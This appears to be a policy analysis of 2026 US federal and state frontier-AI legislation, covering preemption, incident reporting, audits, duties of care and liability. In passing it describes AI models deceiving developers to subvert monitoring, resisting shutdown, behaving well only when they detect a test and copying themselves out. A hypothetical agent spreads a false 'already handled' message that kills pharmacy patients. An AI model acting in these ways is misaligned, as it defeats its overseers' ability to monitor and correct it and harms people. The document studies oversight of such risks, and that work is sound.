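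The White House said it had finished the framework by the August deadline but wouldn't say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Only participating companies were to see the details. Staff went over it on 4 August with companies including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things the public did not know.

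The framework may therefore include tests for loss of control, even though the order never mentions them, but nobody outside the process can check. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, so the public lost another source of information about federal tests.

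Participation is also hard to judge. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part. The Congressional Research Service warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the problems.

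Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer could train its model to do well on a published test, and a detailed list of what a model can break into would be useful to criminals. Neither reason explains why the rules themselves are secret. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026) worry that the federal government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers.

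### The case for a narrow, voluntary programme

Trump could not have made testing compulsory by executive order without the backing of an existing or new statute, and courts would quickly have blocked a permit system that lacked it, according to Just Security. Biden's order cited the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, but used it only to demand information.

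The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, also makes a political argument against compulsion. It fears that if a company needs the White House's approval to earn money from its model, officials can extract concessions that have little to do with safety, including control over the model's output. RANE adds that restrictions on releases could drive customers to Chinese competitors. Companies may also be more candid with testers who cannot punish them.

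The events of June weaken these arguments. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created an involuntary approval system in practice, and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches much the same conclusion. A company that watched the government shut off a competitor's product in an evening probably won't feel free to refuse a request for access. The White House gained the leverage that the James Madison Institute feared, and it did so without any licensing law. A statute specifying exactly what officials may demand might have given it less.

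Limiting the tests to cyber capabilities needs a separate justification. Mythos had made the danger urgent, the NSA knows the subject well, and the results are fairly easy to interpret, because a model either gets into a test network or it doesn't. Tests for loss of control are harder to interpret, since a model may behave well only because it has detected the test. A small programme that works might also be more useful than a broad one that the agencies lack the staff to run.

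These are good reasons to start with cyberattacks, but weaker reasons to leave the other risks out of the order. The legal objections apply only to compulsory measures, so the president could have added loss of control and biological weapons to a voluntary programme without action by Congress. The omission does limited damage while the laws in California, New York and Illinois stand, because they name both risks. It would matter much more if Congress overrode those laws and relied on the June order instead.

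## The Great American AI Act and the line between development and use

On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed the order on cyber testing, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would replace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal duties. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium after warning that Congress could not preempt state laws without federal rules to replace them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the two published the 269-page text as a discussion draft to collect comments before introducing a bill.

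The draft divides power by stage, so states would lose the power to regulate how companies develop AI models but could still regulate how people use them. It has no list of reserved subjects like the one in Trump's December order.

### Section 121

The preemption clause is section 121 of Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. For three years, no state or local government could pass or enforce "any law or regulation specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means whatever a developer does or directs with respect to a model before deploying it, including:

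- setting the objectives of training or fine-tuning
- training the model or otherwise substantially changing its weights
- "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment," whether the model meets the safety or capability thresholds for deployment

States would keep their laws of general applicability and their common law, so an injured person could still sue a developer for negligence. They would also keep laws on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model, such as distributing, offering or using it. Another exception preserves the powers the act itself gives states.

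This is much narrower than the moratorium, and its structure resembles that of the imaginary Act B, which displaced state law only on named subjects. If an unforeseen danger appeared, states could at least regulate the use of the models that caused it.

Most state rules on children and consumers concern products already in use. Under section 121, a state could still require a chatbot to remind teenagers that it is not a person, or stop landlords from using software that screens out disabled tenants. But many precautions against loss of control have to be taken before release. A state could not make a developer test whether a model resists shutdown, hold back a model that fails the test, or give up a training method that rewards deception.

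After release, a state could ban hospitals from using an unreliable agent, or require the company selling it to be able to switch it off. Companies also filter and monitor models that are on sale, and Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every user in June. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) therefore goes too far when it calls development "the only layer where risk mitigation for AI models happens". But switching a model off does little good once it has copied itself elsewhere or its developer has published the weights.

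States might not even be able to order a company to retrain a dangerous chatbot. Under the draft, anyone who fine-tunes a model is the developer of the resulting model, so such an order could count as regulating the development of a new model.

### Models used inside the company

The draft defines "deploy" twice. The general definition, which applies to the federal duties, is to make a frontier model available "to a third party". California's SB 53 uses the same words, according to the text on CounselStack. Section 121 omits them and defines deploying a model as making it "available for use, copying, or combination with other software", without specifying who the users must be.

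If a model counts as deployed once a company's own employees can use it, states could regulate what happens after that, and California could keep its rules on internal use. The missing words support this reading, since courts usually assume that a difference in wording within one statute is deliberate. The draft also refers elsewhere to "internally deployed models", which makes little sense if deployment always involves an outsider.

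The opposite reading, that deployment requires release outside the company, also has some support. Engineers try out early versions of a model throughout its training. If this counted as deployment, section 121 would preempt hardly any state law, and a court would hesitate to read a preemption clause that way. If a model is deployed only on release, everything the developer does with it before then is arguably development, and only the federal government could make rules for an unreleased model that might copy itself out of the company.

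A court might compromise by treating a model as deployed once staff in general start using it for ordinary work. On the text alone, the states seem to have a slightly better case. But even if they won, they could lose authority over the most important internal use, because a state limit on using an unreleased model to build its successor would probably count as regulating development, as it would under the March recommendations. Obernolte and Trahan could settle most of this by stating in section 121 whether internal use is deployment.

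### Three state laws under section 121

A frontier safety law like SB 53 is the easiest case because its framework duties concern how a developer tests a model and decides whether to release it, which is development by definition. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize". As Roll Call points out, the bill does not distinguish federalising a law from preempting it.

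Parts of these laws might survive. For example, if an agent already on sale escapes its user's control and injures someone, a duty to report the injury concerns an event after deployment. New York requires the report within 72 hours and the federal draft within 15 days. A company could obey both, so it would probably argue that the state's reporting duty is part of a single scheme for regulating development, or that a second set of reports would obstruct federal reporting.

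Chatbot laws are harder to classify. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer minors a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The exception for post-deployment activities expressly covers "offering" an AI product, but the company may have to retrain its model to comply. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", and expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling certain meat as a command to slaughterhouses, because otherwise any state could escape preemption by regulating sales. By the same reasoning, a ban on offering certain chatbots could be a command to train them differently. Bullock is unsure whether laws such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act would survive.

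Whether a court strikes down the state law could depend on what companies must technically do to comply. If a company can comply by filtering the chatbot's answers or showing a crisis line number, the state has not told it how to train the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that "the only way to comply is to train the model differently". A court that accepted this argument would have more reason to strike the law down.

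The state could also cite the findings in section 121, which give its purpose as displacing regulation "specifically targeting" development. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* uses the same phrase. A law aimed at children's products does not obviously target development, even if it affects development.

Some child safety laws are more likely to be displaced. Texas's AI law, TRAIGA, prohibits developing an AI system with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material, and Bullock thinks section 121 would almost certainly displace it. Trahan's office counts laws on such material among the general laws that would survive. That is right for an ordinary criminal statute, but TRAIGA explicitly regulates AI development.

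The third example, California's AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. Trahan's office agrees that the draft would displace it. California could argue that publishing a summary is part of offering a model to the public, but a court would probably side with the bill's sponsor because the summary describes training. The office objects to AB 2013 because it applies to developers of every size, including start-ups and volunteers who share their models freely.

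On training data disclosure, the draft is null preemption, because it would displace AB 2013 and put very little in its place. Federal transparency reports would not have to describe training data. Section 123 would create a pilot programme for a documentation template, which might include the date a model's training data ends, but no developer would have to fill it in.

### What the draft offers in exchange

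The draft places many more duties on developers of frontier models. Large developers would have to publish and follow safety frameworks, including rules for deciding whether to use a model internally. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI, the federal testing centre, and publish a report with each new model. Licensed private auditors would check the large developers every six months. The draft authorises $100 million a year for CAISI, which Trahan's office says now receives $15 million.

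As the Future of Privacy Forum found, most of these duties come from the state laws, with some important changes.

| | State frontier laws | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest developer covered | Any revenue | More than $50 million a year |
| Theft of model weights | An incident if it causes death or injury | Always an incident |
| Loss of control | An incident if it causes death or injury | Always an incident |
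| Model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring | An incident, except in tests designed to elicit it | Not listed |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Summaries to the state, normally every three months | A channel for reports, but no stated duty to send any |
| Independent audits | Required only in Illinois, yearly from 2028 | Twice a year, starting within a year |
| Whistleblowers | California protects reports of catastrophic danger | Mainly reports of violations of federal law |

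The wider definition of an incident would fill two gaps in the state laws by requiring developers to report thefts of model weights and losses of control even when nobody was injured. It would also cover "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Read literally, that phrase could include every case in which a user persuades a chatbot to bypass a safeguard, perhaps thousands a day, so the Commerce Department would probably need to narrow it by regulation.

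The same phrase might cover some of the missing cases of deception. If a model hid its actions from a monitoring system, the monitoring would have failed. But if the system caught the model lying, the developer could say that its safeguards had worked and there was nothing to report. This omission is serious because a model that tries to deceive its developer and fails may give the best warning of one that will succeed.

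The draft does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so thousands of small thefts by a swarm of AI agents acting without human oversight could meet the definition of catastrophic risk once the losses passed $1 billion. Small frauds that people commit with a model's help would still fall outside the definition, because each fraudster directs the model.

#### The auditors

The auditors would have to judge both whether a developer follows its own framework and whether its precautions are good enough. Under the draft's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model is likely to bring $500 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. Many people would refuse that gamble, especially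 if the benefits went mostly to the developer and its customers while everyone shared the risk. The draft also does not explain how to weigh deaths against money.

An audit that finds problems might have few consequences. The draft sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an auditor, give it access or submit a report. After the audit, the developer must describe the corrective actions it has taken, "if any". Bullock considers this a serious defect, because a company could complete every step and ignore the auditor's advice.

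CAISI could revoke the licence of an auditor that approved unsafe models, which gives auditors a reason to be careful. But victims of a catastrophe could sue an auditor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so a merely careless auditor would be immune. Some protection may be necessary, since few firms would audit a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them, but this immunity leaves disciplining auditors almost entirely to CAISI.

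Another clause could make the audits less useful. If a company gives CAISI information under CAISI's general duties, no government may use it "to regulate an activity of such entity". Those duties include reviewing audit reports, so a developer could argue that no government may act on its audit. A court would probably follow the specific enforcement provisions instead, but the drafters could easily remove the doubt.

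#### Whistleblowers

Bullock's other main criticism is of the draft's whistleblower protections. They cover employees who report a violation of federal law, whom state laws already protect. A company could create a serious danger without breaking any law, for example by giving an unreleased agent control of the company's security systems. A separate Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public.

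The draft does mention disclosures protected under a statute for federal employees, which covers dangers to public safety. An engineer's lawyer could argue that this reference protects the engineer, but it is unclear how rules for civil servants would apply to a private company, and few engineers would want to risk their careers on that argument. According to Bullock, Trahan's office has signalled that it may be willing to fix both the whistleblower and the audit provisions.

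### The argument from federal capacity

Despite these faults, Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed. AI may create very serious national security problems within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the federal government will have to do most of the regulating, because it has far more money and expertise than any state and is responsible for national defence. An agency cannot acquire that expertise in a few months, so Congress should start building it now.

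Bullock gives two examples of what a federal agency could add. In Illinois, companies will pay their own auditors and will tend to prefer those who cause little trouble. The Illinois act requires "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives no agency explicit power to write them. CAISI could set minimum standards, investigate conflicts of interest and withdraw licences. The second example is xAI, whose published framework complies with SB 53 but describes the company's precautions only in brief, general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more, but the Commerce Department could set a "minimum quality" for frameworks.

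The department's power to make rules would be limited. The bill mostly has CAISI recommend to Congress any changes in definitions, and only for frontier models and their developers, although Trahan's office says the department could update "key statutory definitions". The department could specify when a change to a model or framework is large enough to trigger new duties. It would have no express power to add a new kind of catastrophic risk, so the list of risks would be about as hard to change as the states' lists.

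Bullock admits that the plan relies on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally seemed sceptical of concerns about AI safety. Later reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on models are not encouraging. Bullock answers that a future official could still use the statute, as could the same officials after a frightening incident. This is persuasive, especially after the department's improvised use of export controls against Fable 5.

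None of this requires Congress to preempt state law. CAISI could license auditors and write standards while California enforced its own stricter rules. Republican support depends on the preemption; Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept it.

### One-to-one preemption

Bullock thinks the draft would do more harm than good as written. Besides the frontier laws, AB 2013 and TRAIGA, section 121 would almost certainly displace Colorado's new law on automated decisions and some of California's privacy regulations. Bullock worries most about laws that states have not yet written. As models improve and the dangers become harder to deny, states would probably pass stronger laws from 2027 to 2029, but section 121 would stop them from regulating development.

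The underlying problem is that Section 121 covers the development of every AI model, while the federal duties cover only frontier models from companies with more than $50 million in revenue and deal mainly with catastrophic risk. States could not require the developer of a small protein-design model to test it before release, and the draft would not require it either. The same is true of a frontier model from a start-up with little revenue.

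Bullock instead proposes one-to-one preemption, in which Congress would displace state laws only on the subjects where the draft creates federal duties, namely transparency, incident reporting and audits for catastrophic risk. AB 2013, TRAIGA and the chatbot laws would remain. Some commentators already read section 121 this way. Bullock doubts that a court would, and suggests that the sponsors clarify the text if they agree with that reading.

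A one-to-one clause would still need careful drafting, because its effect depends on how broadly Congress describes each subject. If the subject is "incident reporting for frontier models", states could not require reports of models that deceive their developers, even though the federal draft does not require them. If Congress displaced only state duties that match a listed federal duty, states could require those reports, but developers would have to follow two lists of incidents. The second version is better for addressing loss of control, and the extra cost would be small for companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

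### How others responded

The sponsors' main argument is the need for uniformity. Their Bloomberg Government article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls for "a clear national framework that protects Americans" while supporting innovation. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, warned of a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), published by Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. As with the earlier preemption proposals, this argument is persuasive only where the draft contains a national rule.

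Trahan's office also argues that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure", because state attorneys general could receive the confidential reports and sue developers who break the federal rules. This would help if the Justice Department were unwilling to act. But the attorneys general could only enforce the federal duties, not add to them.

The draft has no child safety rules. According to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, Obernolte's spokesperson said he intends to put them in separate legislation. That could leave a gap if Congress passed this bill and the other one stalled. Leaving the rules out may also make this bill harder to pass because, as Bullock points out, child safety advocates have a lot of political influence and would get nothing in return for the state laws they might lose.

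Industry was divided. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, generally supported the effort but told Roll Call that the "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets. The draft partly addresses this concern by letting developers impose security rules on auditors and by exempting audit reports from freedom-of-information requests. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft a proposal "that Big Tech is celebrating", which is hard to reconcile with Hedger's complaint.

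The House Democratic Commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the moment, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock asked which bill would, since most earlier federal proposals had created only voluntary programmes or committees. That is a reasonable defence of the federal duties, but it does not address Democrats' objections to the preemption.

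More than 200 state legislators from 42 states and both parties signed a letter against the draft, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). They wrote that it would override state laws on development "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". This is true for training data, discrimination and privacy, but not for catastrophic risk, where the draft would go further than the state laws in several ways. The legislators also predicted that companies would use section 121 in court against laws it was never meant to reach, and the chatbot example suggests this concern is reasonable.

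Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock's position is similar. Many observers thought the draft unlikely to get out of committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The sponsors later introduced the part on transparency and audits as the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

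### When the act expires

The preemption would begin as soon as the act became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, and CAISI would have 180 days to set up its system for receiving incident reports. If the act became law on 1 January 2027, California could no longer enforce its framework rules that year, and there might be no federal framework to enforce until 2028. Congress could avoid this gap by starting the preemption on the day the federal duties take effect.

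On 1 January 2030, the preemption, the developers' duties, the audits and CAISI's legal authority would all end. The frameworks and audits would by then have been compulsory for only two years. Trahan's office says the time limit on preemption would force Congress to stay involved, but the limit could also discourage the investment that Bullock wants. Experts may hesitate to join an agency that could close in three years, and firms may hesitate to become auditors.

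The whistleblower section has no expiry date, but it protects people who report violations of federal AI law, and there would be much less of that law after 2030.

When the preemption ended, state laws like SB 53 would probably become enforceable again, because preemption suspends a state law without repealing it. New laws might take longer. Section 121 forbids states to "establish" a law on development, so even a law passed in 2029 to take effect after the preemption ended could face a challenge. Texas's legislature normally meets only in odd-numbered years, so it might have to wait until 2031.

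Each part of the act has its own expiry clause, so Congress could renew some parts and let others lapse. Companies would have a strong reason to lobby for another three years of preemption and much less reason to ask for more audits. If Congress renewed only section 121, state safety rules for AI development would stay blocked after the federal duties expired. Congress could prevent this by making the preemption end automatically when the duties do.

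## Federal proposals of late 2026 and stronger state laws

In the second half of 2026, members of Congress worked on four proposals that would let the federal government stop a dangerous AI model. A House bill from July and a Senate draft from September would also have displaced state laws. By early December, Trahan had revised the House bill and two more bills had appeared. None of these three would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

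### The FRONTIER Act of July

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter successor to their June draft, on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. The House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would forbid states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subject areas:

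- disclosing how they test for and manage catastrophic risks
- having outsiders audit that work
- reporting safety or security incidents to a government

States would keep their generally applicable laws, laws on how people use and deploy AI, rules for their own procurement and laws protecting minors. The areas left to the states therefore again include child safety, but not catastrophic risk.

The clause is still much closer than the June draft to the one-to-one preemption that Bullock had recommended. A state could apparently require a reliable way to shut a model down, for example, because that precaution is not a disclosure, an audit or a report. A company would probably argue that such a law obstructs the federal scheme, and *Geier* shows that a court might agree.

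A court could reasonably read the word "new" in the bill's preemption clause in two ways. A supporter writing for Policy Gradients describes the bill as taking precedence over "new state laws", which would spare California's SB 53. But the clause forbids states to "enforce" such laws as well as adopt them, so "new" could also refer to any duty beyond the federal ones.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is almost the same as the states'. It adds cyber weapons to the weapons item and restores the single-incident condition that the June draft left out. Its reporting rules improve on that draft's. Developers would have to report a model that deceives them outside a test, and large developers would have to send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

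No official could add a risk to the list. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The official could therefore exempt models as training became cheaper, but could not extend the law to a small, efficient model that turned out to be dangerous.

On incident reporting, the preemption is wider than the federal duties. It covers incidents involving any "AI model", but only frontier developers would have to report to the federal government. A state might therefore be unable to make a small company report the theft of its protein-design model, and no federal rule would require a report either. The preemption clauses on disclosure and audits cover only catastrophic risks as the bill defines them, so a state could demand a safety plan for a danger outside that definition, but perhaps not a report when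 that danger caused an accident.

Supporters of the bill expected its licensed private auditors to keep it up to date. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". The bill requires auditors to explain how their methods will keep pace with the technology, and they can lose their licences if those methods become obsolete. But their job is to assess catastrophic risk, so they could keep improving the tests for listed dangers without having to look for others.

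#### The emergency power

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The company could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. The risk need only be "impending", so the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt.

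This would have given the Commerce Department a much clearer procedure than the one it improvised against Fable 5. The section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But both provisions depend on the same list. If a model posed a serious danger that the list omitted, the Secretary could not use the emergency power, and officials might go back to export law.

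### The Senate draft

The Senate draft came from talks among Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on its terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

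The senators had published no text by mid-September, so the wording of the preemption clause and the definition of catastrophic risk were unknown. How much power the government would have was still under discussion. Cruz said the work concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the definition covered only those, the duty of care would not apply to loss of control, and the states might no longer be able to regulate it. If they could not, the result would resemble the imaginary Act A, with a better federal rule for a few named dangers and no regulator for the rest.

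Days later, a coalition of advocacy groups instead asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government and a federal floor that states may exceed, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories include the children's group Common Sense Media. Catastrophic risk is the main reason for acting in this letter, unlike in the 2025 coalition letter against the moratorium.

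The Senate bill appeared far from a deal by 9 October, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

### Three bills that keep stronger state laws

Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act drops the preemption of stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. It still relies on private organisations to assess models. Obernolte, who led the July version, has not formally joined the new one.

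Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff had warned in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and argued for independent monitors inside AI companies.

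Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and later a discussion draft. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators inside the companies would test them before either internal use or release. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The White House had called Utah's frontier AI bill "unfixable" nine months earlier.

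| Proposal | State laws | A danger that no list names | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Displaces state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Outside the audits and the emergency power | Introduced; sent to two House committees |
| Senate draft | Overrides state AI laws | Depends on how the bill defines catastrophic risk | No deal in sight at last report, in October |
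| FRONTIER Act, revised | Keeps stronger ones | No binding federal standard | Trahan's bill, without Obernolte |
| MONITOR Act | Keeps stronger ones | Regulator could refuse approval if its criteria were broad enough | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Keeps stronger ones | Regulator could write a standard; developer could be liable | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |

The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then take control of Congress, which improves the chances of a bill without preemption, although President Trump could veto it.

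### Testing a duty of care

Suppose pharmacies in nine states order medicine through AI agents from several companies. One company's agent learns to clear its queue faster by telling other agents that a delivery is "already handled". The other agents pick up the phrase from these messages and repeat it. Insulin deliveries stop, and 60 people die before anyone finds the cause. Every agent had permission to send messages and stopped as soon as a person told it to.

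The number of deaths meets the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act, but the case meets no other part of the definition. Nobody made a weapon or attacked a computer, no agent did anything resembling murder, and none evaded control. An official could try to demand an incident report by calling this a "loss of control", which the bill does not define, but that term poorly describes an agent that stops when told to.

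A general duty of care can cover an accident that the law did not describe in advance. A regulator enforcing one would have to prove that a careful developer would have foreseen this kind of harm and that a reasonable precaution was available. Courts usually require only that the general type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. The regulator could argue that developers knew agents might pass on false information, and that they should have tested agents in groups or made them check shipping records. The developers would reply that nobody tested for this at the time, which might succeed as a defense for the first accident but would not for a second.

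A statutory duty could let a regulator act on a careless design before anyone was injured, which an ordinary negligence suit does not allow. The regulator would not have to show that a particular company caused a particular death.

The duty would cover only the harms it refers to. If Congress attached it to "catastrophic risk" and defined that term using the states' list, the pharmacy case would fail before a court considered whether the company had taken reasonable care. The Senate draft's reported wording, a duty to design products "with the goal of" preventing catastrophes, could also let a company defend itself by proving good intentions, which a duty to take reasonable care would not allow.

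California tried something similar in SB 1047. The bill would have required reasonable safeguards and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. After Governor Newsom vetoed it, state legislators emphasized transparency more and liability less, the Carnegie Endowment found. The Senate negotiators were therefore reviving an approach the states had largely given up.

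Critics usually object that such a duty is too vague because a developer cannot know beforehand how much testing a court will consider reasonable. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) partly agrees, arguing that courts face more uncertainty about liability without agreed standards. It proposes giving federal agencies six months to publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

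Those levels would make the duty clearer for the three named dangers but would not help the pharmacies. Doctors and carmakers already work under a duty of reasonable care, so some vagueness seems tolerable. Congress could combine detailed standards for known dangers with a general duty covering all others, as federal workplace safety law does.

### Liability for unintended actions

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. American law already treats some dangers in roughly this way. For example, a person who keeps a tiger generally has to pay for injuries it causes if it escapes, however strong the cage was.

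If the bill's liability were equally strict, the families of the pharmacies' customers would have to show that the developer's model took the action, that the action was unintended and that it caused the deaths. They would not have to prove that the developer was careless or could have foreseen the deaths, which makes the rule well suited to dangers nobody has thought of.

Proving the cause could still be hard. One company's agent invented the false message, others repeated it, and another company's agent may have cancelled the order. Courts can hold several contributors responsible for a single injury, but the families would need the companies' records of the messages.

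The rule is less useful against misuse. If a criminal tricks a model into breaking into a bank, the developer did not intend the break-in but the criminal did. Congress would have to specify clearly whose intention determines whether the break-in counts as "unintended." The rule would also do little about a gradual loss of human influence, in which companies intend each decision to hand over more power.

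Liability without fault would be expensive for developers. A developer might withdraw useful agents because it could not insure them, or might have to pay for harm caused by a customer's careless instructions. Supporters can answer that somebody bears these losses anyway, and that the developer can do more to prevent them than the injured person can. This argument is strong when applied to large companies, but weaker for a start-up that cannot pay for a disaster.

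The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related point about a separate blueprint for federal oversight. It argues that liability for severe harms would give the other duties consequences only if someone turned the principle into a workable standard.

### Regulators who can write new rules

A regulator with power to set standards could address an unlisted danger without waiting for a lawsuit. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI might require tests of how agents behave in groups. CAISI would need evidence that the danger was real and the tests were a reasonable response, because companies could challenge the standard in court. It would also have to show that the statute covered this kind of danger, so a narrow definition could defeat the standard as easily as it would defeat a claim under a duty of care.

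Under a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, a regulator can refuse approval until a company supplies the evidence the regulator wants. But someone has to think of asking for that evidence. If nobody had considered what agents might learn from each other's messages, the pharmacies' agents would probably have received their licences.

Another provision of the SAFE AI Act, which does not depend on naming a danger, would let CAISI require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Slower growth would give people more time to notice a new danger before the next model made it worse, though it would not prevent every surprise.

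### What a federal floor does

The lists in the California, New York and Illinois laws would leave out the pharmacy accident for the same reason the July FRONTIER Act would. If Congress enacted a floor with that act's definition, the states would be free to act, but nobody would have to prevent such an accident on the day the law took effect.

States' freedom to act is still valuable. After the accident, California could require developers to test their agents in groups, and it wouldn't have to wait for Congress. Most developers would rather sell one model nationwide than build a special version for California, so the state's law might also protect people in Ohio.

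A federal floor needs careful drafting too, because courts have to decide which state laws are stronger. The July FRONTIER Act would require incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. But California protects some whistleblowers, and the July text has no whistleblower section. A court comparing the laws as a whole might not know which was stricter. Congress could avoid this problem by telling courts to compare individual duties and by stating that no stricter state duty obstructs the federal law. That statement would also make it harder for the Justice Department to argue that state laws conflict with national policy.

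Companies object that a floor makes them follow both state and federal rules. Some of this duplication is real, but the three states with frontier laws could reduce it by expanding their existing arrangements for deferring to equivalent federal standards. A shared reporting form would remove much of the remaining paperwork.

The cost would also fall mostly on companies that can afford it. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need the six-monthly assessments under the July FRONTIER Act. Frontier developers will face some of the expense anyway, because the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has given them until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

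A more serious problem is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest weakness. A new regulator needs time to hire staff, and the Institute for Security and Technology warns that a federal testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to test. But it adds that with only about five frontier companies to assess, government testing could be faster than building a private industry of assessors. An 18-month delay therefore seems long for a bill that relies on government evaluators.

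Under a federal floor, the state laws would at least remain in force during the wait. The July FRONTIER Act had no such protection and would have left the same first-year gap as the June draft. The SAFE AI Act would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but the Secretary would have few federal standards to judge the model by for the first year and a half.

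## The EU AI Act's exclusions and lists

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. It regulates AI systems mainly through a list of uses, but uses an open definition of risk for the most capable general-purpose models. The rules for these models are therefore much better suited to unforeseen dangers. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a law known as the digital omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the resulting text.

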